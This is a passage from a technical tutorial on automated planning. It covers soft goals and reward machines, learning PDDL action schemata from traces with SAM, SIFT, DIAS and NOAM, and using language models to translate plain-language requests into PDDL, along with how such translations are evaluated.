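These figures are for planners that could return any valid plan, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Most of the benefit on solvable tasks came from testing each state. Traps helped the planner solve only eight more of these tasks, but they made a large difference when it had to prove that no acceptable plan existed.

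The comparison is limited in two ways. It left out TCORE, and the three compilations it included suffered badly from the way the translator expanded large formulas. Also, in four of the ten solvable domains, Steinmetz and colleagues generated the avoid conditions themselves by forbidding combinations of roads, which made looking ahead more useful. In three of the other six, every doomed state already satisfied φ, so traps could not give any earlier warning.

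### Soft goals and penalties

A hard constraint on the Lab leaves the courier with no plan at all if someone locks the Garage. If a dirty Lab is undesirable but tolerable, the modeller can use a *soft goal*, which a plan may violate at a price. In PDDL 3, this looks like:

```
(preference lab (always (clean Lab)))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost) (* 3 (is-violated lab))))
```

With this weight, the short way costs 4 + 3 = 7 and the long way costs 5, so an optimal planner takes the long way. It would take the short way for any weight below 1. That threshold depends on the building. If the detour were ten actions longer, the planner would take the short way through the Lab even with a weight of 3. A satisficing planner may ignore the preference, because a plan that violates it is still valid.

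Small differences in how preferences are worded affect a plan's penalty. Gerevini and Long count only whether a preference holds, so making the Lab dirty five times incurs the same penalty as doing it once. A single preference that all ten parcels arrive adds one penalty if any are missing, whereas a separate preference for each parcel adds one penalty per missing parcel.

Planners can handle soft goals without specialised algorithms. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, replace each soft goal with a hard goal that either of two actions can achieve at the end of the plan. One action has zero cost but requires the soft goal to be true. The other doesn't require this, but its cost equals the soft goal's value. On problems from a planning competition, ordinary cost-minimising planners did better with this translation than specialised planners did with the original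 soft goals.

The modeller could instead add a penalty to each action that does the damage, here each move into the Lab. This can lead to a different plan even if the penalty is the same size. Suppose the courier must deliver the parcel and return to the Store, which takes six actions going through the Lab both ways or eight avoiding it. With a single penalty of 1.5, the Lab route costs 7.5 and is the better plan. With a penalty of 1.5 per entry, it costs 9 because the courier enters the Lab twice, so the longer route is better. A per-entry penalty makes sense if every entry does new harm, and a single penalty if the first entry does all of it.

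### The same formulas as rewards

A reinforcement learner has no need of action schemata. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A temporal goal is awkward for such a learner, because the current state may not show whether the robot held the parcel before it entered the Hall. A *reward machine* solves this with an automaton that pays out rewards as it changes state. For the parcel in the Garage, it could be:

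| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | The robot enters the Hall | violated | −w |
| waiting | The robot picks up the parcel | released | 0 |
| released or violated | The robot drops the parcel in the Office | done | 10 |

The learner observes the machine's and the building's states, just as the planner keeps extra atoms. The reward then depends only on what the learner observes and its next action.

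Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that their compiled tasks have the same valid plans as the originals (apart from a final bookkeeping action in LCC), so any plan that a correct planner returns satisfies the constraints, provided the domain model is right. Learning to maximise reward gives no such guarantee. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent. Delivery on the fifth action, through the Hall, is then worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, and delivery on the sixth, avoiding the Hall, is worth about 5.90. If w is below about 0.66, even the best possible learner breaks the rule every time.

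Giving no reward for delivery after a violation removes that incentive but leaves some risk of violation. Suppose a passage beside the Hall also allows delivery in five actions, but the robot skids into the Hall one time in twenty. The passage is worth 0.95 × 6.56, or about 6.23, which is still more than the safe detour is worth, so the learner should accept a 5 per cent chance of violating the formula.

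Real learners also fall short of optimal behaviour, and they may act badly in situations that were rare in training. They usually have to break the rule during training to learn that breaking it is penalised. Planning for an uncertain world can keep the guarantee, but the computation is harder. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, consider an agent that must satisfy its formula whatever happens to the atoms outside its control. Finding a strategy for this agent is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

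## Learning action schemata from experience

The guarantees in the previous section hold only if the domain model is correct, and writing one by hand is slow and error-prone. Model repair needs a draft to start from. An agent without a draft can infer what its actions do from traces, which might come from a person driving the robot or from the agent's own attempts. How much it can learn depends on what the traces contain. The most detailed traces list every state and every action with its arguments, while the least detailed are a series of images.

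### Learning from complete traces

When an action succeeds in a trace, its effects appear as changes to the state. Its preconditions are harder to identify, because they held beforehand along with many facts the action didn't depend on. Juba, Le and Stern point out in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) that a model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every trace of successful actions. A planner using such a model could send the courier straight from the Store to the Office, even though no link connects them.

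Their algorithm, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, starts from the other extreme and treats everything as a precondition. It works with *literals*, which are atoms or their negations (written ¬), built from the schema's own parameters:

```
for each action schema A that appears in the traces:
    pre(A) = every literal over A's parameters
    eff(A) = nothing
    for each recorded use of A, with state s before and s' after:
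        remove from pre(A) every literal that is false in s
        add to eff(A) every literal that is true in s' but false in s
return pre and eff
```

For a recorded move(Store,Hall), for example, SAM tests clean(y) by checking clean(Hall).

Suppose SAM receives a trace of the courier's long route, by the Hall and the Garage, and then a trace of the short route through the Lab. It learns the following about move(x,y):

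| Literal | After the long route | After both routes |
|---|---|---|
| at(x) | Precondition | Precondition |
| ¬at(y) | Precondition | Precondition |
| link(x,y) | Precondition | Precondition |
| link(y,x) | Precondition | Precondition |
| ¬free | Precondition | Precondition |
| ¬clean(x) | Precondition | Precondition |
| ¬clean(y) | Precondition | Effect |
| at(y) | Effect | Effect |
| ¬at(x) | Effect | Effect |

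(SAM also keeps ¬link(x,x) and ¬link(y,y), because no room has a link to itself.)

On the long route, the robot never entered a clean room, so ¬clean(y) is still a precondition after the first trace. The Lab is clean, so move(Store,Lab) is inapplicable and the planner returns the five-action plan. In the second trace, the robot enters the Lab while clean(Lab) is true, so SAM drops ¬clean(y) as a precondition. Because the Lab isn't clean afterwards, SAM also adds ¬clean(y) as an effect, which is the same as deleting clean(y). The learned schema now allows the four-action plan.

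Some of the remaining preconditions are wrong. The robot was holding the parcel during all five recorded moves, so SAM keeps ¬free as a precondition, and the planner can't move the robot with an empty gripper. If the goal is in(p,Office) ∧ at(Store), the planner finds no plan, because the robot would have to drive back without the parcel. The precondition link(y,x) does no harm in this building, but in another it would stop the planner from sending the robot through a one-way door.

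### Why SAM's plans work

Juba and colleagues prove that any plan made with SAM's model also works under the true model. The proof works because, throughout learning, the learned preconditions include all the true ones and every learned effect is a true effect.

Both facts hold at the start, when SAM assumes that each action has every literal as a precondition and no effects. SAM removes a precondition only if the action worked without it, so it never removes a real one. It adds an effect only if the literal became true when the action ran. Since nothing else changes the state, the action must have caused that effect.

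If the learned model allows an action in some state, all the learned preconditions hold there, so all the true ones do too, and the action is applicable. The action might still have a true effect that SAM hasn't learned. That literal must have been true before every recorded use, because otherwise SAM would have learned the effect from the change. SAM has therefore kept the literal as a precondition, and the learned model allows the action only where the literal is already true, so the missing effect makes no difference. The predicted next state is correct, and the same argument applies to each later step until the goal.

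After the courier's first trace, for example, SAM's model doesn't include the fact that driving into a clean room makes it dirty, but it allows moves only into rooms that aren't clean.

SAM's model is also no more restrictive than safety requires. If a literal was true before every recorded use of an action, the traces can't rule it out as a precondition, so a learner that drops it may produce plans that fail. Juba and colleagues prove that SAM's model allows every plan allowed by any other safe model consistent with the same traces.

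### How many traces SAM needs

A safe model can still be too restrictive to be useful. Juba and colleagues give a number of traces, m, that is enough to make this unlikely:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the model learned from m traces can solve all but a fraction ε of new tasks. N is the number of different atoms that SAM can build from each schema's parameters, added up over all schemata:

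N = Σ_{F,A} Π_t arity(A,t)^arity(F,t)

For each predicate F and schema A, the product is the number of ways to fill F's arguments with A's parameters of the right type t. The courier task has nine such ways for move and six each for pick and drop, so N is 21.

The bound comes from counting models. Each atom can be positive, negated or absent in a schema's preconditions, and likewise in its effects, so there are at most 3^(2N) possible models. If a model is too restrictive for more than a fraction ε of traces, the chance that m random traces all fit it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that SAM returns any such model is therefore at most 3^(2N) × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

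For the courier, with ε and δ both at 5 per cent, the answer is 983 traces. The number of rooms makes no difference, since SAM learns one schema for all of them. But the result depends on new tasks coming from the same distribution as the training tasks. If every training task ended with the delivery, even a thousand traces wouldn't show the robot moving with an empty gripper.

In practice SAM often needs far less data. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from planning competitions, and it recovered the true model from a single trace in 11 domains and from two traces in the other. FAMA, an older system, needed at least as much data in every case. On the largest task in one domain, FAMA used 52 recorded actions and SAM used 16. But the experimenters stopped when the learned model matched the true one, and someone without the true model can't tell when that happens.

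The proof assumes that the traces record every state completely and correctly, that actions are deterministic, and that their effects are unconditional. It also assumes that no action uses the same object for two of its parameters. If a trace contains light(Hall,Hall), after which the light in the Hall is on, the effect of the schema light(x,y) could be lit(x), lit(y) or both. An extended version of SAM adds special versions of such an action that can be used only where the uncertainty makes no difference, for example where x and y are again the same room. The number of these versions can grow exponentially.

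A similar difficulty arises when several robots act at once and it is unclear which of them caused a change. Mordoch, Karat and colleagues extend SAM to this case in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, but under some conditions there is no upper limit on the number of traces their basic algorithm needs.

### When traces omit the arguments

A computer game might record that a player used "pick up" without recording where the item was. *Planning Domain Model Acquisition from State Traces without Action Parameters* (Balyo, Suda and colleagues, 2024) studies traces that contain full states but only the names of actions, not their parameters. It shows that learning schemata from these traces is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Learning is still practical in many domains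 because most actions have few parameters.

Reiter and colleagues use a neural network, DIAS, for the same problem. DIAS has a fixed number of slots for an action's arguments, five in their main tests. For each recorded transition, it selects an object for each slot. It also stores the probabilities that each literal over the slots is a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect. It uses these to predict the next state, and training adjusts the probabilities to reduce the errors. Training also favours few effects and many preconditions, much like SAM, as long as predictions don't suffer. After training, each precondition or effect with a probability above one half becomes part of an ordinary schema.

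Reiter and colleagues checked whether each learned model allowed the same next states as the true one, using 500 states from each of three tasks larger than the training task. DIAS passed in 110 of 140 training runs, including all ten runs in nine of the 14 domains and some runs in three more. Balyo and colleagues' method learned six of the 13 domains they tested, using a single trace for each. In four of the others, it missed preconditions about objects that the action doesn't change.

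DIAS has no safety guarantee, and its failures show how it depends on its data. In one run on a logistics domain, it learned that unloading a package requires the city to have a second location that isn't an airport, because the training task always had one. It never learned either of two satellite domains from names alone. In one of them, 78 per cent of the recorded picture-taking actions changed nothing, since the satellite already had the picture. DIAS can explain such a record equally well by supposing that a precondition failed, so it can't use these records to correct a mistaken precondition.

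### Learning from actions alone

Other traces record actions with their arguments but no states, so the learner has to work out which predicates exist. LOCM, a system by Cresswell, McCluskey and West, follows each object through the trace and builds a small state machine from the order of the actions that involve it. A parcel, for example, alternates between pick and drop, which suggests that it is either held or not held. LOCM handles long traces but can miss predicates. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) gives an example in which an action needs two conditions, set by two different actions, and cancels both. LOCM finds only one condition, because one is enough to explain why the action can't happen twice in a row.

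Their own algorithm, SIFT, proposes predicates and tests each against the traces. Each proposal specifies which actions change the predicate and which of their arguments it applies to. SIFT assumes that an action never adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Successive changes to the same atom must therefore alternate between adding and deleting it.

Take the trace pick(p,Store), move(Store,Hall), drop(p,Hall), pick(p,Hall), and two proposed predicates of parcels:

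- {pick[1], drop[1]}: pick and drop change the predicate for their first argument, and nothing else does. The changes for p come in the order pick, drop, pick. If pick adds the atom and drop deletes it, the signs alternate, so the proposal passes. It corresponds to holding(p).
- {pick[1]}: only pick changes the predicate. The two picks are now successive changes, so they need opposite signs, but pick can have only one. SIFT rejects the proposal.

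For a larger set, SIFT gives one member a sign and works out the others from it, rejecting the proposal if any member would need both signs. This takes time proportional to the length of the traces. SIFT also uses the traces to infer object types, which rules out most proposals in advance. In a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, the types reduced the number of possible two-place predicates from 16,383 to 12.

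Once SIFT has its predicates, it works out when each atom was true. Like SAM, it then keeps as an action's preconditions the literals that held before every use of that action. No action changes the links between rooms, so SIFT doesn't find them this way. It instead records which pairs of rooms the robot has moved between, and somebody has to supply these pairs for a new building.

The courier's move schema breaks SIFT's main assumption because it deletes clean(y) even when y isn't clean. If the robot enters the Hall twice in a trace, SIFT rejects {move[2]}, the proposal that corresponds to clean. The learned model then contains nothing about cleanliness, so a planner using it can't take into account whether the Lab is clean.

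Gösgens and colleagues trained SIFT on five random traces in each of 14 domains and tested the results on larger tasks. In 12 domains, the models learned from traces of 25 to 800 actions passed every test. The researchers chose roughly the shortest lengths that gave perfect results, so the experiment shows how little data can be enough but doesn't measure how reliable a given amount is. With one trace instead of five, the success rate was still 100 per cent in four domains but only 36 per cent in a delivery domain.

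The two failures were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Grid, which involves locked cells. Even with traces of 10,000 actions, the success rate was 4 per cent in Sokoban and zero in Grid. Random pushing in Sokoban soon gets a box stuck in a corner, which makes much of the puzzle unreachable. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes, traces of 300 actions were enough.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of traces is always enough to learn an equivalent model, if the traces also record when two states are the same. However, there may be no general way to tell whether a particular set is enough.

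### Noise and images

SAM discards a precondition after a single counterexample, so one sensor error can make its model unsafe. Suppose a recorded state wrongly omits link(Store,Lab) just before the robot drives from the Store to the Lab. SAM then permanently drops the precondition link(x,y), and later plans can send the robot into walls. Juba and colleagues believe that SAM could be extended to handle random errors if these are equally common for all atoms, or if their rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. Older systems such as ARMS look for the model that fits the traces best overall, which tolerates some errors but gives no guarantee of safety.

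Reiter and colleagues tested DIAS with noise by randomly changing atoms from true to false, or the reverse, in its training data:

| Average changes per transition | Runs with an exact model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 of 140 |
| 1 | 27 of 70 |
| 2 | 19 of 70 |
| 4 | 7 of 70 |
| 8 | 1 of 70 |

More data didn't solve the problem. At two changes per transition, it helped in only one of the five domains that they examined.

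A system that learns from images must also recognise which atoms are true. An early system, LatPlan, learned from images of states, but its models didn't carry over to tasks with different sets of states. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, learn schemata from images with no record of the actions. Their system trains networks to predict the states, the actions and the action model together, so one network's mistakes can become training data for the others. If the image network often mistakes the Hall for the Garage, for example, the action model could adapt to fit the error. To prevent this, an optimisation program regularly takes a sample of the predictions and finds the closest logically consistent set of states, actions and schemata, which the networks then use as training targets.

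*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also learns from images, but when part of the state is hidden. Like SIFT, it assumes that actions add only atoms that are false beforehand, which would rule out some ordinary PDDL schemata.

### Exploring with a safe and an optimistic model

An agent can also collect its own traces. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, which learns while it tries to solve a series of tasks and can handle numbers such as the courier's battery level. NOAM keeps a safe model, which it learns only from successful actions, and an optimistic model, which it also learns from failures and which allows an action unless there is evidence against it.

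Suppose every move uses 2 units of charge, and the robot has moved successfully with 5 units and with 3 but failed with 1. The safe model allows moves only between 3 and 5 units, the range of the successes, so the robot can't move if its battery is charged to 10. With several numeric variables, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the successes. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) is the source of this method. The optimistic model puts a boundary halfway between the failure and the nearest success, at 2 units, and allows moves at any level above it.

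For each task, NOAM looks for a plan with the safe model, then with the optimistic one. If neither leads to the goal, it explores, giving priority to actions whose success the two models leave open. After 80 training tasks in each of nine domains, Mordoch and colleagues tested both models on new tasks:

| Domain | Safe model: solved | Optimistic model: solved | Optimistic model: plan contained an inapplicable action |
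|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 71% | 94% | 1% |
| Driverlog | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword | 96% | 93% | 7% |

On average, the optimistic model solved 80 per cent of tasks and the safe model 71 per cent. The safe model never produced a plan with an inapplicable action, but the optimistic model did on 12 per cent of tasks, mostly in Pogo, a crafting task from the game Minecraft.

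Sword, another Minecraft task, shows one way an optimistic model can be wrong. Crafting sticks adds four to the agent's supply. During training the agent always had none when it did this, so both models learned that crafting *sets* the number of sticks to four. The safe model also kept "no sticks" as a precondition, so its predictions were correct. The optimistic model lacked this precondition and predicted the wrong number whenever the agent already had sticks.

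Caution explains only some of the tasks that the safe model left unsolved. In about two-thirds of them, the planner ran out of time before finding a plan or showing that none existed. Mordoch and colleagues suspect that safe models become more complex as learning proceeds, which slows the planner. A faster planner might therefore solve some of these tasks.

NOAM's assumptions limit where it can be used. A failed action has to leave the state unchanged, and the experiments allowed up to 50,000 failed attempts in a single round of exploration. That is possible in a simulator but not with a robot whose failed actions can cause collisions. The safety guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. In Farmland, rounding errors caused 4 per cent of tasks to end with a plan that missed its numeric goal.

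### Choosing between safety and optimism

The two approaches can produce very different results, as the goal of delivering the parcel and returning to the Store shows. SAM's model, learned from the courier's two successful traces, gives no plan because the robot has never moved with an empty gripper. An optimistic model like NOAM's, learned from the same traces, has no preconditions, because no failure has shown that any are necessary. Its shortest plan is the single action drop(p,Office), carried out from the Store before the robot has picked up the parcel. When that fails, the learner can infer its first information about preconditions, which is that drop requires at least one of at(x), holding(p) and ¬free.

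If failed actions do little harm and can be undone, the optimistic model is the better choice. It also speeds up learning, because a plan made with the safe model contains only actions that are already certain to work, so the agent learns little from carrying it out. In two of NOAM's domains, Rovers and Satellite, a version that used only the optimistic model solved more training tasks than the full system did.

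The safe model is preferable if a failure could break something or the agent can't replan afterwards. But a task may be solvable even when the safe model gives no plan. And "safe" means only that the plan will work. For example, after its second trace, SAM's model lets the robot drive through the Lab and make it dirty.

NOAM tries the safe model first, which is a reasonable compromise when some failures are acceptable. If no failure is acceptable, a person can supply the missing experience. Once the person has driven the robot from the Office back to the Store with an empty gripper, SAM can remove ¬free from its preconditions for move, and the planner can then find the six-action plan.

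## Turning plain-language tasks into planning models

Someone who wants a robot to deliver a parcel usually has no traces of its past work and doesn't want to write PDDL, but they can describe the job in ordinary language. A large language model can translate that description into PDDL. A planner, rather than the language model, then searches for a plan and checks every precondition.

### From a request to a plan

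PDDL splits a task into a domain file, which contains the domain model, and a problem file, which contains the rest. Suppose a user describes the building and the robot, then adds, "There's a parcel in the Store. Please take it to the Office." A typical system works like this:

1. The language model lists the objects (a parcel and five rooms) and the predicates (at, in, link and so on).
2. It writes the schemata for move, pick and drop.
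3. It writes the initial state and the goal condition.
4. A parser checks that both files are legal PDDL.
5. A planner searches for a plan.
6. If the parser or planner fails, the system adds the error message to the prompt and asks the language model for a corrected file.

The problem file should look something like this:

```
(define (problem delivery)
  (:domain courier)
  (:objects p - parcel
            Store Lab Office Hall Garage - room)
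  (:init (at Store) (in p Store) (free) (clean Lab)
         (link Store Lab) (link Lab Store)
         ; and the other eight links
  )
  (:goal (in p Office)))
```

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, misused predicates and incomplete initial facts among the errors that this kind of feedback exposes. A parser can point to the line with a missing bracket, but a missing fact is harder to fix. If the language model leaves `(free)` out of the initial state, the robot can't pick anything up, and the planner may report only that no plan exists. The language model then has to work out which fact is missing.

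### LLM+P

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this method, a person supplied the domain file. OpenAI's GPT-4 received a description of the task and one worked example, a simpler description with its problem file. GPT-4 then wrote the new problem file, a widely used planner called Fast Downward solved it, and GPT-4 translated the plan into English.

For a block-stacking task, GPT-4 produced a file that the planner could solve only when it was given the worked example. Without the example, the file contained an invented predicate, "empty", and omitted the fact that one block was on the table.

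Liu and colleagues tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains, and compared LLM+P with GPT-4 writing the plan directly after seeing an example:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone: valid plans | LLM+P: valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | 25% | 85% |
| Termes | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | 15% | 90% |

Without the worked example, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain. When the example was included, most failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner had no route between them. Search time also limited success, which fell to 20 per cent in Barman and 10 per cent in Tyreworld when the planner had to find an optimal plan within 200 seconds.

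### Three kinds of correctness

A translation can be correct in three different senses: the files parse, the task is solvable, and the task means what the user meant. Here are three faulty versions of the courier's problem file:

| Mistake | Parses? | Solvable? | Means what the user meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal lacks a closing bracket | No | – | – |
| The initial state omits free | Yes | No | No |
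| The goal is in(p,Lab) | Yes | Yes | No |

The last mistake could easily happen if the user had written, "The parcel is for the Lab team, but they want it left in the Office." A language model might treat the Lab as the destination. The planner would then return pick(p,Store), move(Store,Lab), drop(p,Lab), which is valid and optimal for the goal in the file. The robot would carry out the plan without error, and the user would discover the mistake when they found no parcel in the Office.

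A planner's guarantee covers only the files it is given. It can't check whether those files match the request, because it never receives the request. A more powerful planner has the same limitation, and so does a separate program that checks the plan against the same files.

A faithful translation may also be unsolvable, like the earlier goal of leaving the parcel in a clean room. If the system keeps prompting the language model for corrections until the planner succeeds, the language model may break a correct planning model by removing clean(y) from move's delete effects. The planner would then find a plan that doesn't work.

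Other requests have no faithful translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals, of which PDDL can express only 45. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals, and more than half came from people who had no experience with PDDL and hadn't seen the domain models. Suppose such a user asks the courier to deliver the parcel *quietly*. The domain model has no predicate for noise, so a system that always produces a goal might write in(p,Office). That goal parses and has a plan, but it leaves out "quietly". The system should tell the user that it can't represent that part of the request.

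### How Planetarium measures meaning

Testing the third kind of correctness is difficult because different files can describe the same task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that compares a generated problem file with a reference file, assuming that both use the same domain file.

The test first adds to each goal every atom that is true in all reachable states satisfying that goal. For example, it treats in(p,Office) and in(p,Office) ∧ free as the same goal, because free is true in all nine reachable states where the parcel is in the Office. Adding at(Office) would change the goal, because without it the robot could drop the parcel and leave.

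Next, the test turns each task into a graph. Every object and atom is a node, and edges connect each atom to its objects. Labels record each atom's predicate, the position of each argument and whether the atom belongs to the initial state or the goal. The tasks are equivalent if the nodes of one graph can be paired with those of the other so that all the edges and labels match.

The comparison ignores names, so calling the Lab "room2" throughout is harmless. But ignoring names can also make the test miss a real error. If the Lab were as dirty as the other rooms, the building would be symmetric about the Store, with the Garage and the Office in matching positions. By the test's definition, a file with the goal in(p,Garage) would then be equivalent to one with in(p,Office).

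Zuo and colleagues used templates to generate 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions state every fact, while others summarise, as in "gather all balls into one room". With the domain file but no worked example, GPT-4o produced these results:

| Test | GPT-4o's problem files that passed |
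|---|---|
| Parseable | 96.1% |
| Solvable | 94.4% |
| Equivalent to the reference | 24.8% |

The best result came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. After training on the benchmark's examples, it reached 34.2 per cent.

Misread requests explain only some of the planning models that were solvable but incorrect. The language models also often declared object types in domains that didn't have any, probably because their training data included typed versions of these domains. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those declarations.

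*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites the range from 24.8 to 34.2 per cent as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. Both figures describe models from 2024, so they are poor estimates of what current models can do. The distinction between solvable and correct files still matters, because a high share of files can be solvable even when few are correct.

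Extending the test to more domains is slow because each one needs its own efficient method for completing the goal descriptions. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses an equivalence check like Planetarium's for the same three domains. For other domains, including all those with numbers or durations, it compares the structure of the files.

### Training an orchestrator

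Newer systems also write the domain file and divide the repairs among specialised prompts or programs called agents. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, called the orchestrator, drafts the domain and problem files. After each planning attempt, the orchestrator reads the error logs and chooses an agent, for example to fix the syntax or restore a missing constraint. The experiments allowed up to four rounds.

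La Malfa and colleagues tested the system on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a planning benchmark for language models. With GPT-5.4, it solved between 90 and 100 per cent of each set, compared with 7 to 49 per cent when GPT-5.4 wrote the plans directly. Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged about 98 per cent with or without the system. PlanBench tasks are also relatively easy to translate because the prompts specify the actions' preconditions and effects, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes.

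Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched a reference answer. When it judged the same results three times, the success rate for one set varied by 12 percentage points. The reference answers were sometimes questionable too. In trip-planning tasks from a second benchmark, Natural Plan, the request could reasonably mean that a travel day counts as time spent in both cities or only in the city of departure. The reference answers used the first reading, whereas GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 used the second.

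Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, replaced the orchestrator with a small model that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Their system, HALO, has 21 agents: 13 from La Malfa and colleagues' code, five ordinary programs that repair plans, and three new prompts that address modelling errors such as missing initial facts. HALO follows fixed rules in three cases: it calls an agent to write the domain file if there is none, calls the syntax agent if there is a syntax error, and stops if the plan is valid. Otherwise, the trained model reads the files and error logs and outputs a number from 0 to 20 that identifies the next agent.

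To train this model, Mangannavar and colleagues recorded GPT-5-mini acting as the orchestrator and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 such runs to 5,000 by rewording requests and renaming objects, then used a language model to select the best 2,000. These runs yielded 12,000 to 15,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the agent chosen for it. The main version of HALO is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

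| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini as orchestrator | Gemini-3-Flash as orchestrator | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan (calendars, meetings and trips) | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical puzzles and planning domains | 93.0% | 93.0% (some domains only) | 95.8% |

HALO made about half as many language-model calls as the system with GPT-5-mini, for example 2.2 instead of 4.8 per task on PlanBench. When the researchers left four of the 11 domains out of training, the success rate on those domains stayed within about eight percentage points of the rate on familiar ones.

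The success rates are harder to interpret because Mangannavar and colleagues count a task as solved if the plan is valid for the files that the system wrote. A courier file with the mistaken goal in(p,Lab) would count as a success, and HALO's third rule would stop the process before any agent compared the goal with the request. A training run with the same mistake would also pass the validity filter, although the language model that selected the best runs might reject it.

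The baseline scores may also not be comparable with HALO's. All four figures for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash on PlanBench and Natural Plan equal the averages from La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, where success meant agreeing with a reference answer. If Mangannavar and colleagues reused those figures, HALO's 37-point lead over GPT-5-mini on Natural Plan comes from comparing scores on two different measures. In the earlier experiments, GPT-5-mini's system scored only 8 per cent on trip planning, the task with the disputed travel days.

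The claimed saving, from about $0.18 per task to $0.004, is probably too large as well. According to the paper's appendix, the cost of the baselines includes the repair agents' calls to language models, while HALO's figure covers only running the small model. The experiments provide reasonably good evidence that a small model can choose sensible repairs with fewer calls, but they don't show that it produces more faithful translations.

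### Checking a translation

One remedy is to translate the finished plan into English for the user, as LLM+P and La Malfa and colleagues' system both do. A user who wanted the parcel in the Office would immediately spot the error in "Pick up the parcel in the Store, drive to the Lab and put it down." Errors are harder to spot in a plan with 50 actions, and an omitted requirement such as "keep the Lab clean" doesn't appear in the plan.

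Paraphrasing the goal condition is shorter and more direct: "The job is finished when the parcel is in the Lab. Nothing else matters." Fixed templates are safer for this than a language model that has seen the request, because the model might restate the request instead of what the file contains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* uses templates to produce its English descriptions from PDDL files, and a system could do the same with its own translations.

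Test tasks are better suited to checking the domain model. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the systems receive only a plain-language description, and a hidden PDDL model is used to check their plans. *PDDLCoder* describes a benchmark that runs each plan in a separate simulated environment. Either method could reveal that a generated move schema lacks the link precondition. Building the hidden model or the simulator takes much of the effort that automatic translation was supposed to save. That is worthwhile if hundreds of requests will use the same domain model, but it doesn't check a goal that a user has just typed. To check the goal, the system could describe a few final states and ask the user whether each would count as success. If the generated goal puts the parcel in the Lab and the user says that wouldn't count, the goal is wrong.

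A system can also produce several independent translations and test each one's plan against the others' goals. It should test each pair in both directions, because one direction alone can miss a difference between the goals. If one translation has the goal in(p,Office) and another has in(p,Office) ∧ at(Store), the second translation's plan satisfies both goals, but the first's satisfies only its own.

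Agreement between translations is only weak evidence that they are right, because language models tend to make the same errors. Several models in Planetarium added the same unnecessary types, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 interpreted travel days in the same way. If two translations each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but shared errors make this more likely. Disagreement between translations is still a good reason to ask the user what they meant.

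## Finding a plan by search

A person may have written the domain model, a program may have learned it from traces, or a language model may have translated it from English. In each case the planner has the same job, and it uses only the information about parcels or rooms that the files contain.

### Grounding

Most planners first turn the schemata into ground actions. The courier task has 35 ground actions, because there are 25 ways to fill move's two parameters with rooms and five ways each to fill in pick and drop. Fifteen of the moves can never happen because they have no link to drive along.

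A simple procedure finds such useless actions in advance. The planner starts a collection with the atoms of the initial state, then includes the add effects of every action whose preconditions are all in the collection. It repeats this until nothing new appears, and it never removes an atom. For the courier, this leaves 20 ground actions and 13 of the 17 atoms. The other four, which no action can make true, are the clean atoms for rooms that start out dirty. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, a planner from 2000 that builds only the actions that pass this kind of reachability test.

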